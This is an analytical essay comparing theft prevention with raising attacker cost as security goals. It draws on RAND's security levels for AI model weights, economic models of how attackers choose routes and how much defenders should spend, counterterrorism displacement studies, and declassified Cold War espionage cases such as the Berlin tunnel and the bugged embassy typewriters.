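# Raising Attacker Cost versus Preventing Theft Outright as a Security Goal

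## The two goals and the outcomes between them

A government that wants a foreign secret badly enough, such as a cipher, a jet engine design or the weights of an AI model, can put hundreds of people to work for years on stealing it. The secret's holder can try to prevent the theft altogether. Or they can assume that a thief with that much time will probably succeed, and try to make the theft slower, more expensive, riskier or smaller.

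The goal of prevention is to stop a given attacker from obtaining the secret over a stated period. The goal of raising attacker cost is to make theft take more money, time, skill or risk, even though it remains possible.

Ordinary measures such as good locks serve both goals, so the distinction matters mainly once the defender has used them up and must choose where to spend the next million. Prevention requires closing every route to the secret, such as network intrusion, a recruited employee, a hidden device, or a purchase, because the thief needs only one. RAND, an American research organization, listed 38 methods of stealing an AI model in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from password guessing to armed break-in, and warned that money spent against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. A defender who aims only to raise the attacker's cost can succeed by hardening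 two routes out of five, provided the other three already cost the thief more than those two did.

### What a claim of prevention contains

A claim that something is "secure against a state" means little until the speaker names the attacker, the probability and the period. Commenters on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argued over all three when discussing how to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. One commenter wanted "state proof" protection, and another, jbash, replied that no such thing exists. The first then defined it as an 80 to 90 percent chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years. jbash took "top-priority" to mean a priority of the whole Chinese state, on a level with its own survival, and said that nobody could get that much protection against such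 an effort. The first commenter had meant one of the three cyberattacks that China ranks highest in a given year. jbash still thought two years was too much to expect for a file in use.

Neither of them offered data, and the numbers are one person's interpretation, but we can work out what they would imply. If a secret has an 80 to 90 percent chance of staying safe for two years, and the risk stays the same from year to year, its chance of staying safe for ten years is between 33 and 59 percent (0.8 and 0.9, each to the fifth power). If two states try independently and equally hard to steal it, the two-year figure falls to between 64 and 81 percent. So the same security might count as prevention for a secret that matters for only two years, but give roughly even odds for one that has to last ten. The ten-year estimate assumes a steady risk, but the first commenter expected that defenders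 might soon face larger efforts than any so far.

### Four outcomes short of prevention

Four outcomes lie between full protection and easy theft: rerouting, delay, smaller scale and greater risk to the attacker. The examples below are invented and all concern one engine maker whose drawings a foreign intelligence service wants.

Rerouting is the attacker's move to another route after the defender hardens the first. Economists have modelled which route a calculating thief picks next. The engine maker air-gaps the computers holding its drawings, cutting them off from every outside network, so the service that used to read the drawings from abroad recruits a draughtsman. This switch helps the company only if the draughtsman delivers less than the intrusion did, delivers it later, costs the service more or involves more risk.

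With delay, the thief gets the same secret later. The service needs six years to get drawings it could have had in one, and by then the company is selling its next engine. How much the delay helps depends on the secret's shelf life, which is how long it stays valuable to the thief. A five-year delay helps a great deal if the shelf life is four years, but not much if it is forty. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of the know-how behind AI models, distinguishes between how soon general progress makes a secret obsolete and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. For AI techniques, it gives a range from weeks to years.

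Smaller scale means the thief gets only part of the material. If the company divides its drawings equally among ten offices that cannot open each other's files, a spy in one office can copy only a tenth of them. Losing a tenth of the files does not necessarily mean a tenth of the harm, and some secrets can hardly be divided. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought some of the most transformative ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call.

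Greater risk to the attacker means that the thief is more likely to lose something valuable with each attempt, such as an agent, a tool or a diplomatic relationship. If the company starts searching bags at the gate, the draughtsman can still carry drawings out, but the guards may catch him on any given evening, and the service then loses him and perhaps the officer who runs him. Attackers can lose tools in a similar way. RAND notes that a state that exploits a secret flaw in widely used software may reveal the flaw and lose it for its other operations.

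These outcomes overlap. If an intelligence service fears that its draughtsman will be caught, it will ask him for drawings twice a year instead of every week, so the greater risk also reduces the scale of the theft.

Deterrence by threat of punishment is a separate approach. A government that threatens sanctions or expulsions tries to change what happens to the thief afterwards, but the drawings remain just as easy to steal. Bag searches make the theft itself harder and more dangerous. The two approaches overlap when a captured agent goes to prison, but a workable division is that security determines the chance of getting caught and the threat determines the penalty.

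A company that detects a theft afterwards may be able to change a cipher or drop a design, but detection does not bring the drawings back. Detection during a theft can cut it short, so it belongs with the intermediate outcomes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme of this sort for AI models. The scheme is explicitly designed to lengthen covert exfiltration (the unauthorized transfer of data out of the place where its owner holds it) from minutes and hours to days and years, but it delays only thieves who care about staying covert.

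### Model weights and RAND's five levels

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model does its job well. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model is far cheaper. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. He also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from them.

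An owner whose model weights are stolen loses more than the money spent on training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival country with stolen weights could erase a technological lead that may be years long. It adds that many safeguards against misuse are built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), with a stated number of people, length of time and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales.

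| Level | A system at this level | Attacker class | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | can likely thwart amateur attempts | OC1: hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | OC2: individual professional hackers, groups making a low-priority attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
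| SL3 | can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | OC3: criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money but already have access |
| SL4 | can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4: many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
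| SL5 | could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top such institutions | OC5: the most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets cover only the specific operation. States in the top two classes also have infrastructure they built for earlier work, over decades in the case of OC5. RAND therefore cautions against judging a defence's strength by the full price of defeating it. If a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, a state that already has one pays much less to use it again.

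In RAND's table, systems at the first four levels "can likely" thwart their attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them, which is a statement about what someone might reasonably assert. RAND defines the attackers precisely but attaches no number to "likely" and no period to any level. The forum commenter's 80 to 90 percent over two years was a rough reading of SL5 that supplied both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. Without "claimed" and "most", this is a slightly stronger claim than RAND's. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but the task force wants AI companies to have the option of it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft does not settle whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough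 without a government's help.

A single security level can serve both goals. An SL4 system that works as defined prevents most theft by OC4 operations. Against the most capable states, it raises the cost of theft by forcing them to mount a top-priority operation of up to $1 billion instead of a standard one of up to $10 million. According to RAND, such states can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a state does not consider the weights worth a top-priority operation, it goes without them or looks for a cheaper substitute, so the weights stay safe even though the defence could not have stopped a full effort.

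### When an intermediate outcome counts as a gain

Making a theft slower or more expensive does not in itself help the owner. An intermediate outcome is a gain only if the total loss is smaller than it would have been without the security. That total includes losses by every route, from everyone who holds a copy, for as long as the secret stays valuable. If the engine maker's air gap leads the intelligence service to steal the same drawings from a parts supplier with weaker security, the company's own records look better but the total loss is the same.

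Loss also means value lost, and a count of stolen files can mislead badly about that. Suppose the service used to take 100 drawings a year over the network, and its draughtsman now carries out 30. By number, theft has fallen by 70 percent. But the draughtsman knows which drawings matter. If his 30 hold nine tenths of the value, the real reduction is 10 percent. If he also explains the failed tests that nobody wrote down, the company has paid for an air gap and is worse off than before. (The price of the air gap is a separate sum, to set against the gain once someone has established that there is one.)

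The test is hard to apply because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. Many thefts also stay hidden. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and SecurityWeek, a trade publication, points out that someone could steal and misuse weights without anyone knowing. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of known thefts can therefore mislead in either direction. New security often comes with better monitoring, so known thefts may rise while actual thefts fall. Known thefts may also fall while actual thefts continue, if thieves switch to methods that are harder to detect.

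The thief's alternatives are just as hard to determine. The claim that the air gap delayed the service by five years depends on what the service would have done without it. The draughtsman may already have been on its payroll, and the intrusion may only have duplicated what he delivered, in which case ending the intrusion protected nothing. The service's files might settle the question, but outsiders can seldom read them until decades later, if at all.

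People may also credit the air gap for a fall in thefts that had other causes. That same year, the two governments might sign a trade agreement, the service might get a new chief with other interests, or its country's engineers might solve the problem themselves and no longer need the drawings. A comparison with similar companies that had no air gap would help, if the same service wanted their drawings just as much. Such a comparison is rarely available when one determined state is after one secret.

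## What economic models predict when one route is hardened

Outsiders can rarely observe what a thief would have done against a weaker defence, so economists work it out from assumptions. They suppose that the thief wants a secret of a certain value and that each route to it costs a certain amount, then calculate which route he would take. Such a model helps identify what would have to be true for hardening a route to be worth the money, but it is not evidence that any intelligence service behaves this way.

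### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder described a simple version of this calculation for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They advised designers to compare the cost of getting round a protection, its "work factor", with the likely attacker's resources. For example, a four-letter password has 456,976 possible values. They thought it might be adequate against someone who had to type every guess at a terminal, where trying them all would take 53 days at one guess every ten seconds. An industrial spy whose computer could try a million passwords a second would get through them all in less than half a second.

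Saltzer and Schroeder took the idea of a work factor from analysts of physical security and warned that it suits computers only imperfectly. A safe-maker can time how long a drill takes to get through a steel door. Many computer protections cannot be broken by systematic effort, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. A work factor also describes only one mechanism, and a spy who finds the password too strong can bribe somebody who knows it.

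### The attacker's choice

A fuller calculation covers every route to the secret. For each one, the attacker works out

p × V × 2^(−t/h) − C

and he takes the route with the largest result. Here p is the chance of success, V is what the secret is worth to him today, and t is the time the theft takes. The secret's half-life, h, is the time in which it loses half its value, so 2^(−t/h) is the share of the value left when the secret arrives. C is the cost, including the risk of losing agents or tools, in the same units as V. If every route comes out below zero, he leaves the secret alone.

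Economists who study terrorism use similar reasoning. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of their work, describes defensive measures as attempts to raise the cost of an attack (C) or to limit its chance of success (p).

In an invented example, a secret is worth 1,000 to an attacker, who can either break into the owner's network or recruit an insider. The owner then hardens the network.

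| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Time | Net gain if the secret never ages | Net gain with a 12-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, before hardening | 0.9 | 5 | 1 month | 895 | 844 |
| Network, after hardening | 0.1 | 100 | 1 month | 0 | −6 |
| Human agent | 0.5 | 50 | 18 months | 450 | 127 |

For the secret that never loses its value, the attacker uses the network before the hardening and has a 0.9 chance of success. Hardening cuts that chance to 0.1, which makes the network worthless to him, so he recruits the agent instead. The owner's security staff can truthfully report that an intrusion now has only a 0.1 chance of success, but the attacker's chance of getting the secret has fallen only to 0.5.

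The next-best route therefore limits how much the owner gains by hardening any one route, and he can reach that limit sooner than he expects. If an intrusion still costs the attacker 5, he gives up on the network once its chance of success drops below 0.455. Spending more to lower that chance from 0.455 to 0.1 achieves nothing unless the owner also makes the agent harder to recruit or easier to catch.

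Hardening a route can even harm the owner, although it never makes the attacker better off. At a 0.46 chance of success, the attacker stays on the network, because 455 is still better than the 450 he would get by using the agent. At 0.45, he switches to the agent and succeeds half the time. The owner can end up worse off because the second route can be both more expensive and more reliable, and the owner gets no benefit from the attacker's extra spending.

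Raising the cost of a route without lowering its chance of success is a weak measure when the secret is valuable. Suppose the hardening had raised the cost of an intrusion from 5 to 100 and left the chance of success at 0.9. The attacker would still expect a net gain of 800 from the network and would keep using it. He would switch to the agent only if the cost of an intrusion rose above 450, ninety times its original level.

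### What delay is worth

If the secret loses half its value every 12 months, the attacker still moves from the network to the agent, but the value he can expect to take falls from about 849 to about 177. The lower odds of success alone would reduce it to 472. The remaining drop of 295 occurs because the agent takes 17 months longer than the intrusion, and the secret loses value during that time.

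Delay helps the owner only if the secret loses value with age. With a half-life of ten years, the agent would deliver an expected 451, compared with 500 for a secret that never ages, so the same delay would be worth little. If the secret ages very fast, delay can amount to prevention. With a half-life under about 5.4 months, neither the agent nor an attack on the hardened network covers its cost, so the attacker gives up even though the owner has done nothing about agents.

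The 18-month figure applies only if the attacker starts from nothing. A service that placed its agent years ago may get the secret within a month, and then it can expect 472. Most of the delay also occurs only once, because an agent who has settled in can copy next year's secrets as soon as they reach his desk. An owner with one secret to protect until a certain date therefore gains more from delay than a laboratory that produces a new one every few months.

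An owner who discovers the theft can sometimes make the stolen information lose its value sooner. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a commander who changes a tactical plan, which makes the stolen copy worthless.

V and h are also much harder to estimate than the example suggests, although economists have tried to calculate the returns to East German espionage. And the value to the thief is only a proxy for the owner's loss, which may be large even when the thief gains very little.

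### How much to spend

The best-known rule for a security budget comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with one set of information to protect. If somebody attacks, the attack succeeds with probability v, the information's vulnerability. They write L for the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks, so a firm that does nothing can expect to lose vL. Spending an amount z on security lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z, v), and every further dollar achieves less than the one before. The firm's net benefit is

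[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and it should go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

In one of their cases, a successful attack costs the defender $400,000, and every attack succeeds if the information is unprotected. Spending z dollars on security lowers the probability of success to 1/(z/100,000 + 1). The best budget is $100,000, which halves the expected loss to $200,000. Spending another $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $67,000, to about $133,000.

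The best budget here is 25 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget is always below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent, for two families of breach function: v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. Under the second family, highly exposed information is very expensive to protect. With the same L and α, the firm should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe enough, and nothing when v is above about 0.7, because the money would make too little difference. Their example is a firm's plan to sell a business unit, which can leak from so many sources that even mild secrecy may cost too much.

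People often quote the 37 percent figure without its strict conditions. The breach function must belong to a suitable family. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound holds more widely, and later theorists who relaxed a condition found optimal budgets of up to 100 percent of expected loss. The firm must face no new fixed costs, but an air gap requires a large outlay before it protects anything. The model covers one period and one threat, whose likelihood the firm cannot affect. The firm must also be risk-neutral, meaning it treats a one percent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

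Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and write that their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets", which rules out most of what states try to steal from one another. An AI developer that wants a figure would do better to calculate a break-even point from its own losses than to use their 37 percent.

The model also does not help in choosing between prevention and cost-raising. Gordon and Loeb assume that no finite budget makes vulnerable information perfectly secure, so their result that firms should stop well short of perfect security is not evidence against attempting it.

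The fixed threat is the most serious problem here, because an attacker who cannot respond cannot switch to another route. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who makes his own decisions. The defender's best budget is then generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure. It also jumps at certain points as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so a small error in estimating that vulnerability could lead to a very wrong budget.

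### The iterated weakest link

Rerouting is central to Böhme and Moore's (2010) iterated weakest link model, a game played in rounds.

1. The defender faces a list of possible attacks, each of which he can block with one particular defence. He knows what every defence costs him but has only a rough idea of what every attack would cost the attacker.
2. He ranks the attacks from cheapest to dearest as well as he can and decides which of them, if any, to block.
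3. The attacker knows the true costs. He uses the cheapest attack still open, provided that it is profitable.
4. The defender sees which attack it was and can block it before the next round. The attacker then moves to the next cheapest.

Fraud on British bank cards followed this pattern. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud without a physical card, such as online fraud, rose much higher than the banks had forecast.

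In Böhme and Moore's main numerical case, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. There are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more. If the defender knows these costs exactly, he buys 11 defences. The cheapest remaining attack then costs $26,000, which is more than the $25,000 the attacker would take from the defender, so the attacks stop.

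This is close to the best case for cost-raising, since the defender stops every attack while leaving 14 of the 25 routes open. But it works only because the attacker stands to gain so little. The most expensive attack on the list costs $39,000. In this model, an attacker who stood to gain more than that, say $40,000, would still attack if any route were open, so the defender would have to block all 25 and prevent theft outright.

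Waiting to buy some defences becomes rational when the defender is unsure which attack is cheapest. Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must buy all defences at once with one who can add more after each round.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if he has one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if he can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
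| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, the patient defender suffers more attacks but wastes less money. His return on security spending is 52.8 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for the defender who has to guess in advance. At high uncertainty, the defender who has to guess buys no defences, because he cannot tell which are worth buying. Large upfront costs make waiting less worthwhile, so at moderate uncertainty they lead the patient defender to buy more at the start.

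All this relies on attacks that are small and visible. In Böhme and Moore's example, one attack takes 2.5 percent of the asset's value, and the defender learns from it where to spend next. A bank can learn from card fraud in the same way. But the owner of a cipher or a set of model weights may lose nearly everything in the first successful theft and never find out, in which case he learns nothing by waiting. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, and they note that a policy response may still be necessary where his insecurity harms other people.

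An owner in that position can pay to find his weak points before anyone attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done while engineers are still building a system. Such work both reduces the defender's uncertainty about his vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs.

### Rerouting among terrorists

The best-known measurement of rerouting comes from research on terrorism. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled the different kinds of attack together so that they could see whether a fall in one kind was followed by a rise in another. They also tested whether the number of attacks changed when governments introduced each of six policies.

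Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but led terrorists to carry out more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages). Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which relied on the threat of punishment and combined two laws passed in 1984 with an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

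Enders explained the results in much the same terms as the attacker's formula. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, he said that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources as businesses do, so they switch to similar kinds of attack when one kind takes more resources. NSF, the American science-funding agency, reported Sandler's conclusion that attacking people instead of buildings may have meant fewer incidents but more harm to people. The invented example had the same perverse result, with the attacker's second choice doing more damage than a half-hardened first choice.

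Other studies support the fall in hijackings more strongly than the rise in other attacks. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had already found that metal detectors were the most successful of four policies. *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, a study of hijackings before 1986, found that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Researchers disagree about rerouting. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) point out that research on ordinary crime finds displacement "far from inevitable", and that protecting one target often also reduces crime at unprotected targets nearby. A review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures and described the substitution effect of airport security only as a possibility.

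This caution applies to any study that compares outcomes before and after a policy, because the difference may also reflect other changes made around the same time. For example, American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, and the United States and Cuba signed an agreement against hijacking in February.

Individual cases can at least show that rerouting happens. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey that in 2003 gave up on the well-defended American embassy and attacked a British consulate instead.

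That cell could get much of what it wanted from a different building belonging to another country. A thief who wants one particular engine design cannot settle for another, so he can switch only among ways of reaching that design or its copies. This may make him easier to stop if there are few copies, or more persistent if there is no substitute. Halving bombings also saves lives, but halving successful thefts of the same file may do no good, since the thief needs it only once.

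Terrorists also want publicity, so researchers can count most of their attacks from news reports. Spies try to stay hidden, so an equivalent study of espionage would record thefts through the hardened route but miss many of the thefts through the routes spies used instead.

### When the attacker is a state

All these models assume that the attacker compares costs. This assumption seems doubtful for a state that can spend $1 billion on a single operation, the figure RAND gives for the most capable states' highest priorities. Such a state can ignore C if C means money.

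But even a rich state has a limited number of people who can break into a well-defended network or run an agent, and each of them can do only so much in a year. Even if money is no constraint, the state must therefore weigh an operation against the other secrets that the same people could steal. In the earlier example of the secret that never ages, suppose that the agent occupies one skilled team for 18 months. The operation has an expected yield of 500, or about 28 a month. If the team could take secrets worth 50 a month from other targets, the state would give up 900 by running the agent, so it should drop him. If other targets offer only 10 a month, the state would give up 180, so it should go ahead.

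On this reading, raising costs can work well against a state's ordinary priorities, though the owner's government gains little if the state steals from another company nearby instead. If the secret is a top priority worth ten times as much, the agent yields about 278 a month, far more than the other targets offer. The state will run him and may also attack the hardened network, since even a one-in-ten chance at something so valuable is worth a team's time. Cost then hardly affects the decision, and the owner gains only from measures that lower the chance of success or, if the secret loses value with age, make the theft take longer.

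Exposure differs from money and staff time because a state cannot simply buy back a captured agent's access or an exposed tool's secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people used to military security often wanted to keep a system's design secret because secrecy could raise an attacker's costs, "especially the risk of detection". An owner who wants to raise a state's costs should therefore pay to make thieves easier to catch before paying to make their tools more expensive. How much this achieves depends on how much the state minds getting caught, which varies between states and over time.

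The formula also assumes that the state acts as a single person who can switch freely between routes. In the United States, the National Security Agency breaks into foreign networks, while the CIA recruits agents. A hacking unit that loses access to a network does not start recruiting agents. It may try the same network again or find another target, while the agent-runners carry on as before. In that case nobody switches routes, and hardening is worth more than the formula predicts. If both routes in the example had been in use from the start, with independent chances of success, hardening the network would cut the chance of losing the secret from 0.95 to 0.55.

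## Declassified Cold War cases: ciphers, hidden devices and agents

During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments each strengthened their protection of secrets the other was trying to steal. Enough files are now open to follow five cases. These cases bear on whether a state that loses one route to a secret looks for another or was already using one, a question the economic models settle by assumption.

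### The Soviet cipher change of 1948

After the Second World War, the US Army's codebreakers could read messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. *The Korean War* (2005), a National Security Agency (NSA) history, compares their position to the codebreaking successes of the world war. Over a few months in 1948, the codebreakers lost access to all of these ciphers, a disaster they called "Black Friday".

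According to NSA's longer history of its Cold War work, on 25 August 1948 the Army intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff to send encrypted messages only by landline, not by radio. One radio link after another went silent, and when they came back they used new ciphers and procedures.

The Soviets probably knew what to fix because they had a spy among the codebreakers. William Weisband, a linguist with the American army's codebreaking agency, had worked for Soviet intelligence since 1934, and NSA's *Days of Bourbon* names him as the likely source. The longer history lists other possible sources, including captured German codebreakers and Soviet agents in the British government, such as Kim Philby. Few defenders get such a good account of their own weak points, so the Soviet success may not show what hardening usually achieves.

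*Candle in the Dark* (Davis, 2017) describes how the Americans turned to unenciphered messages, collecting ordinary telegrams from the Soviet civil network. New arms factories in the Urals, Central Asia and Siberia had outgrown the secure cables, so their telegrams went by radio. American stations had picked up some of this traffic since 1945, but Davis writes that it became important only in 1948, when enciphered military messages were no longer available. This is better evidence of rerouting than most of the cases provide, although the Americans were expanding a route they already had.

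The new route needed only cheap equipment but a lot of labour. The Army and Navy received a little over $200,000 to build receivers, but staff had to sort huge numbers of telegrams by hand and throw most of them away. A single telegram seldom meant much until an analyst had connected it with others. Together, the telegrams gave a partial picture of the Soviet economy and arms industry, including the atomic programme, but only limited information about the political leadership. By the early 1950s, the telegrams were fewer and less useful.

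Other ways of gathering intelligence were riskier or achieved less. In Stalin's last years, the CIA had no secret agents in the Soviet Union. British aircraft that flew over a Soviet missile range in 1953 came back full of bullet holes, and the hundreds of balloons the Americans floated across the country in 1956 achieved little. The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet defences, did much better for 24 missions. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down and captured the pilot, and President Eisenhower promised to end flights over their territory.

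CrimeReads reports that, by some estimates, the Soviet cipher change known as Black Friday was the worst intelligence loss in American history, and links it to the failure to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. Soviet messages in the old ciphers, which the Americans could read, might have given a warning, but nobody can be sure that they would have mentioned the attack.

The Soviet Union's best ciphers resisted attack for years. In 1956, a committee led by Navy captain Jack Holtwick considered a concentrated computer attack on Soviet scrambled communications. To have any chance of success, the attack would have needed a machine costing about $5 million a year and 900 more people. In 1957, a panel of outside advisers leaned towards thinking that the effort against high-grade Soviet ciphers was hopeless and did not deserve funding. So a rich state did weigh the cost of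 attacking its main adversary. NSA has blacked out too much of its history for outsiders to tell how the attack went, but the new ciphers appear to have protected the most sensitive messages for about a decade, while factory telegrams leaked.

### The Berlin tunnel

The order of August 1948 moved encrypted messages onto cables. In 1955 the CIA and MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, tapped Soviet military cables in Berlin from a tunnel that ran under the border from the American sector. According to the CIA's internal history, *The Berlin Tunnel Operation* (1968), one reason for the project was that landlines might fill the gaps left by sources lost from 1948 onward.

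The cipher change made the Americans keener to tap cables, which looks like rerouting, but the history also gives other reasons for the Berlin operation. The British told the CIA in 1951 that they had been tapping Soviet cables from tunnels in Vienna "for some years". CIA engineers had separately found a technique in the late 1940s that promised to recover text from intercepted signals. The two services might well have tried tapping cables in Berlin even without the cipher change.

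The first working tap came six years and eight months after the Soviet order. Planning began in 1951, when a network of agents inside East Berlin's post and telecommunications office helped the CIA identify the cables that carried the important circuits. Digging lasted from August 1954 to February 1955. The tunnel ran 1,476 feet to reach a two-inch-thick cable under a main road. The project cost $6.7 million, and the two centres that processed the recordings employed 317 and 350 people at their peaks.

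The tap ran for 11 months and 11 days and yielded 368,000 Soviet conversations. The staff transcribed them in full and eventually produced 1,750 intelligence reports. American and British officials considered the tap their main source of early warning about Soviet intentions in Europe. In October 1955, for example, it revealed a Soviet decision to create an East German army, in time to inform the Western delegates at a conference in Geneva.

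The Soviets knew about the tunnel before digging began because George Blake, an MI6 officer they had recruited while he was a prisoner in North Korea, told his Soviet contact about the plan in late 1953. The Soviets still let the digging and tapping go ahead. The CIA's history concludes that their exact reasons will probably never be known. One plausible reason is that stopping the tunnel would have pointed to a traitor among the few people who knew of it. The CIA found no evidence that the Soviets used the cables to plant false information.

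If the Soviets were protecting Blake, they judged him to be worth more than the secrets on three cables. The tunnel's yield is a poor measure of how well the cables were protected, because the Soviets had learned of the theft in time to prevent it and apparently chose not to.

The tunnel was also unusual because its discovery did the thieves little harm. The Americans had planned to deny all knowledge of it, and the CIA staff most closely involved had expected the Soviets to hush it up to save face. Instead, the acting Soviet commandant in Berlin invited the press to tour it. According to the CIA, the operation's daring and skill delighted reporters outside the Soviet bloc, and American prestige rose. Exposure did more damage in the U-2 case, where it ended flights over the Soviet Union and left a pilot in a Soviet prison, so defenders may not be able to rely on exposure to deter a state.

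### Bugged typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad

Encryption protects a message only after somebody has encrypted it. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence collected American diplomats' text as their secretaries typed it, using electronic devices hidden in sixteen IBM typewriters, thirteen in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. The devices sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and radioed the results to a nearby listening post. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes the devices and Project GUNMAN, the NSA operation that found them.

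The Americans had concentrated on protecting their cipher equipment. When NSA searched the embassy's machines, many of its specialists expected to find a bug in the cipher gear, and the technician who eventually found one had examined all of that gear before he came to the typewriters. The Soviets may have turned to the typewriters as an easier way to get the messages. But they had been listening to American diplomats long before this. In 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the ambassador a carving of the Great Seal of the United States with a microphone inside, and it hung in his residence until 1952. The Soviets were also buying the settings of US Navy cipher machines while they were bugging the typewriters. Strong ciphers made typewriters more attractive to bug, but the Soviets were trying several methods at once and might have bugged them anyway.

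The cost of the devices to the Soviets is unknown. NSA's analysts counted five generations of them and found electronics more advanced than some of its engineers had ever seen. Installing one was easy by comparison. The engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour, and Soviet customs officials probably had possession of the typewriters before delivery. The Soviets seem to have needed no American accomplice who might lose his nerve or confess.

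The risk of discovery was also low. American inspectors found an unexplained antenna in an embassy chimney in 1978 and examined typewriters that year, but the technician X-rayed only the motor and power parts, and the devices then in use ran on batteries. The Americans eventually learned of the threat from an ally that had found a bug in its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the bugged machine as a teleprinter. In 1984, NSA replaced about ten tons of the embassy's equipment, shipped the old machines home and had about 25 people search them. They found the first device on 23 July. Two years later, Congress provided $35 million for embassy security.

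Nobody could establish how much the Soviets had learned. The State Department destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not find out who had used the bugged typewriters. Maneki's figures are some evidence that the Soviets placed the bugs with some care. The embassy needed 250 new typewriters, but NSA could obtain only 50 and used them to replace machines in the most sensitive areas. Six of the 44 typewriters that went back to the United States, or 14 percent, contained devices. Searchers later found seven more bugged typewriters in the embassy. If these came from the about 200 that NSA had not replaced, the rate there was less than 4 percent. The numbers are small, but if the Soviets did favor sensitive areas, the share of typewriters bugged is a poor measure of the loss.

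Soviet embassies had a much simpler defence, which was to forbid staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters. Manual ones were shipped from Moscow in diplomatic bags and kept in sealed containers when not in use. The rule was somewhat inconvenient, but it removed the equipment that this kind of device exploits, much as an air gap removes a network connection. American inspectors had to find each new generation of device, often with equipment from the 1950s, while the Soviet rule would have worked equally well against all five generations.

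### John Walker's key lists

By the late 1960s, the US Navy used cipher machines that were of little use to a thief without the key list, which gave the machine's settings for each period. This mattered because the Soviets had several ways of learning about the machines. North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in January 1968, and an Army warrant officer had been selling the Soviets technical details since 1963. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American services had always assumed that their messages would stay safe as long as the key lists did.

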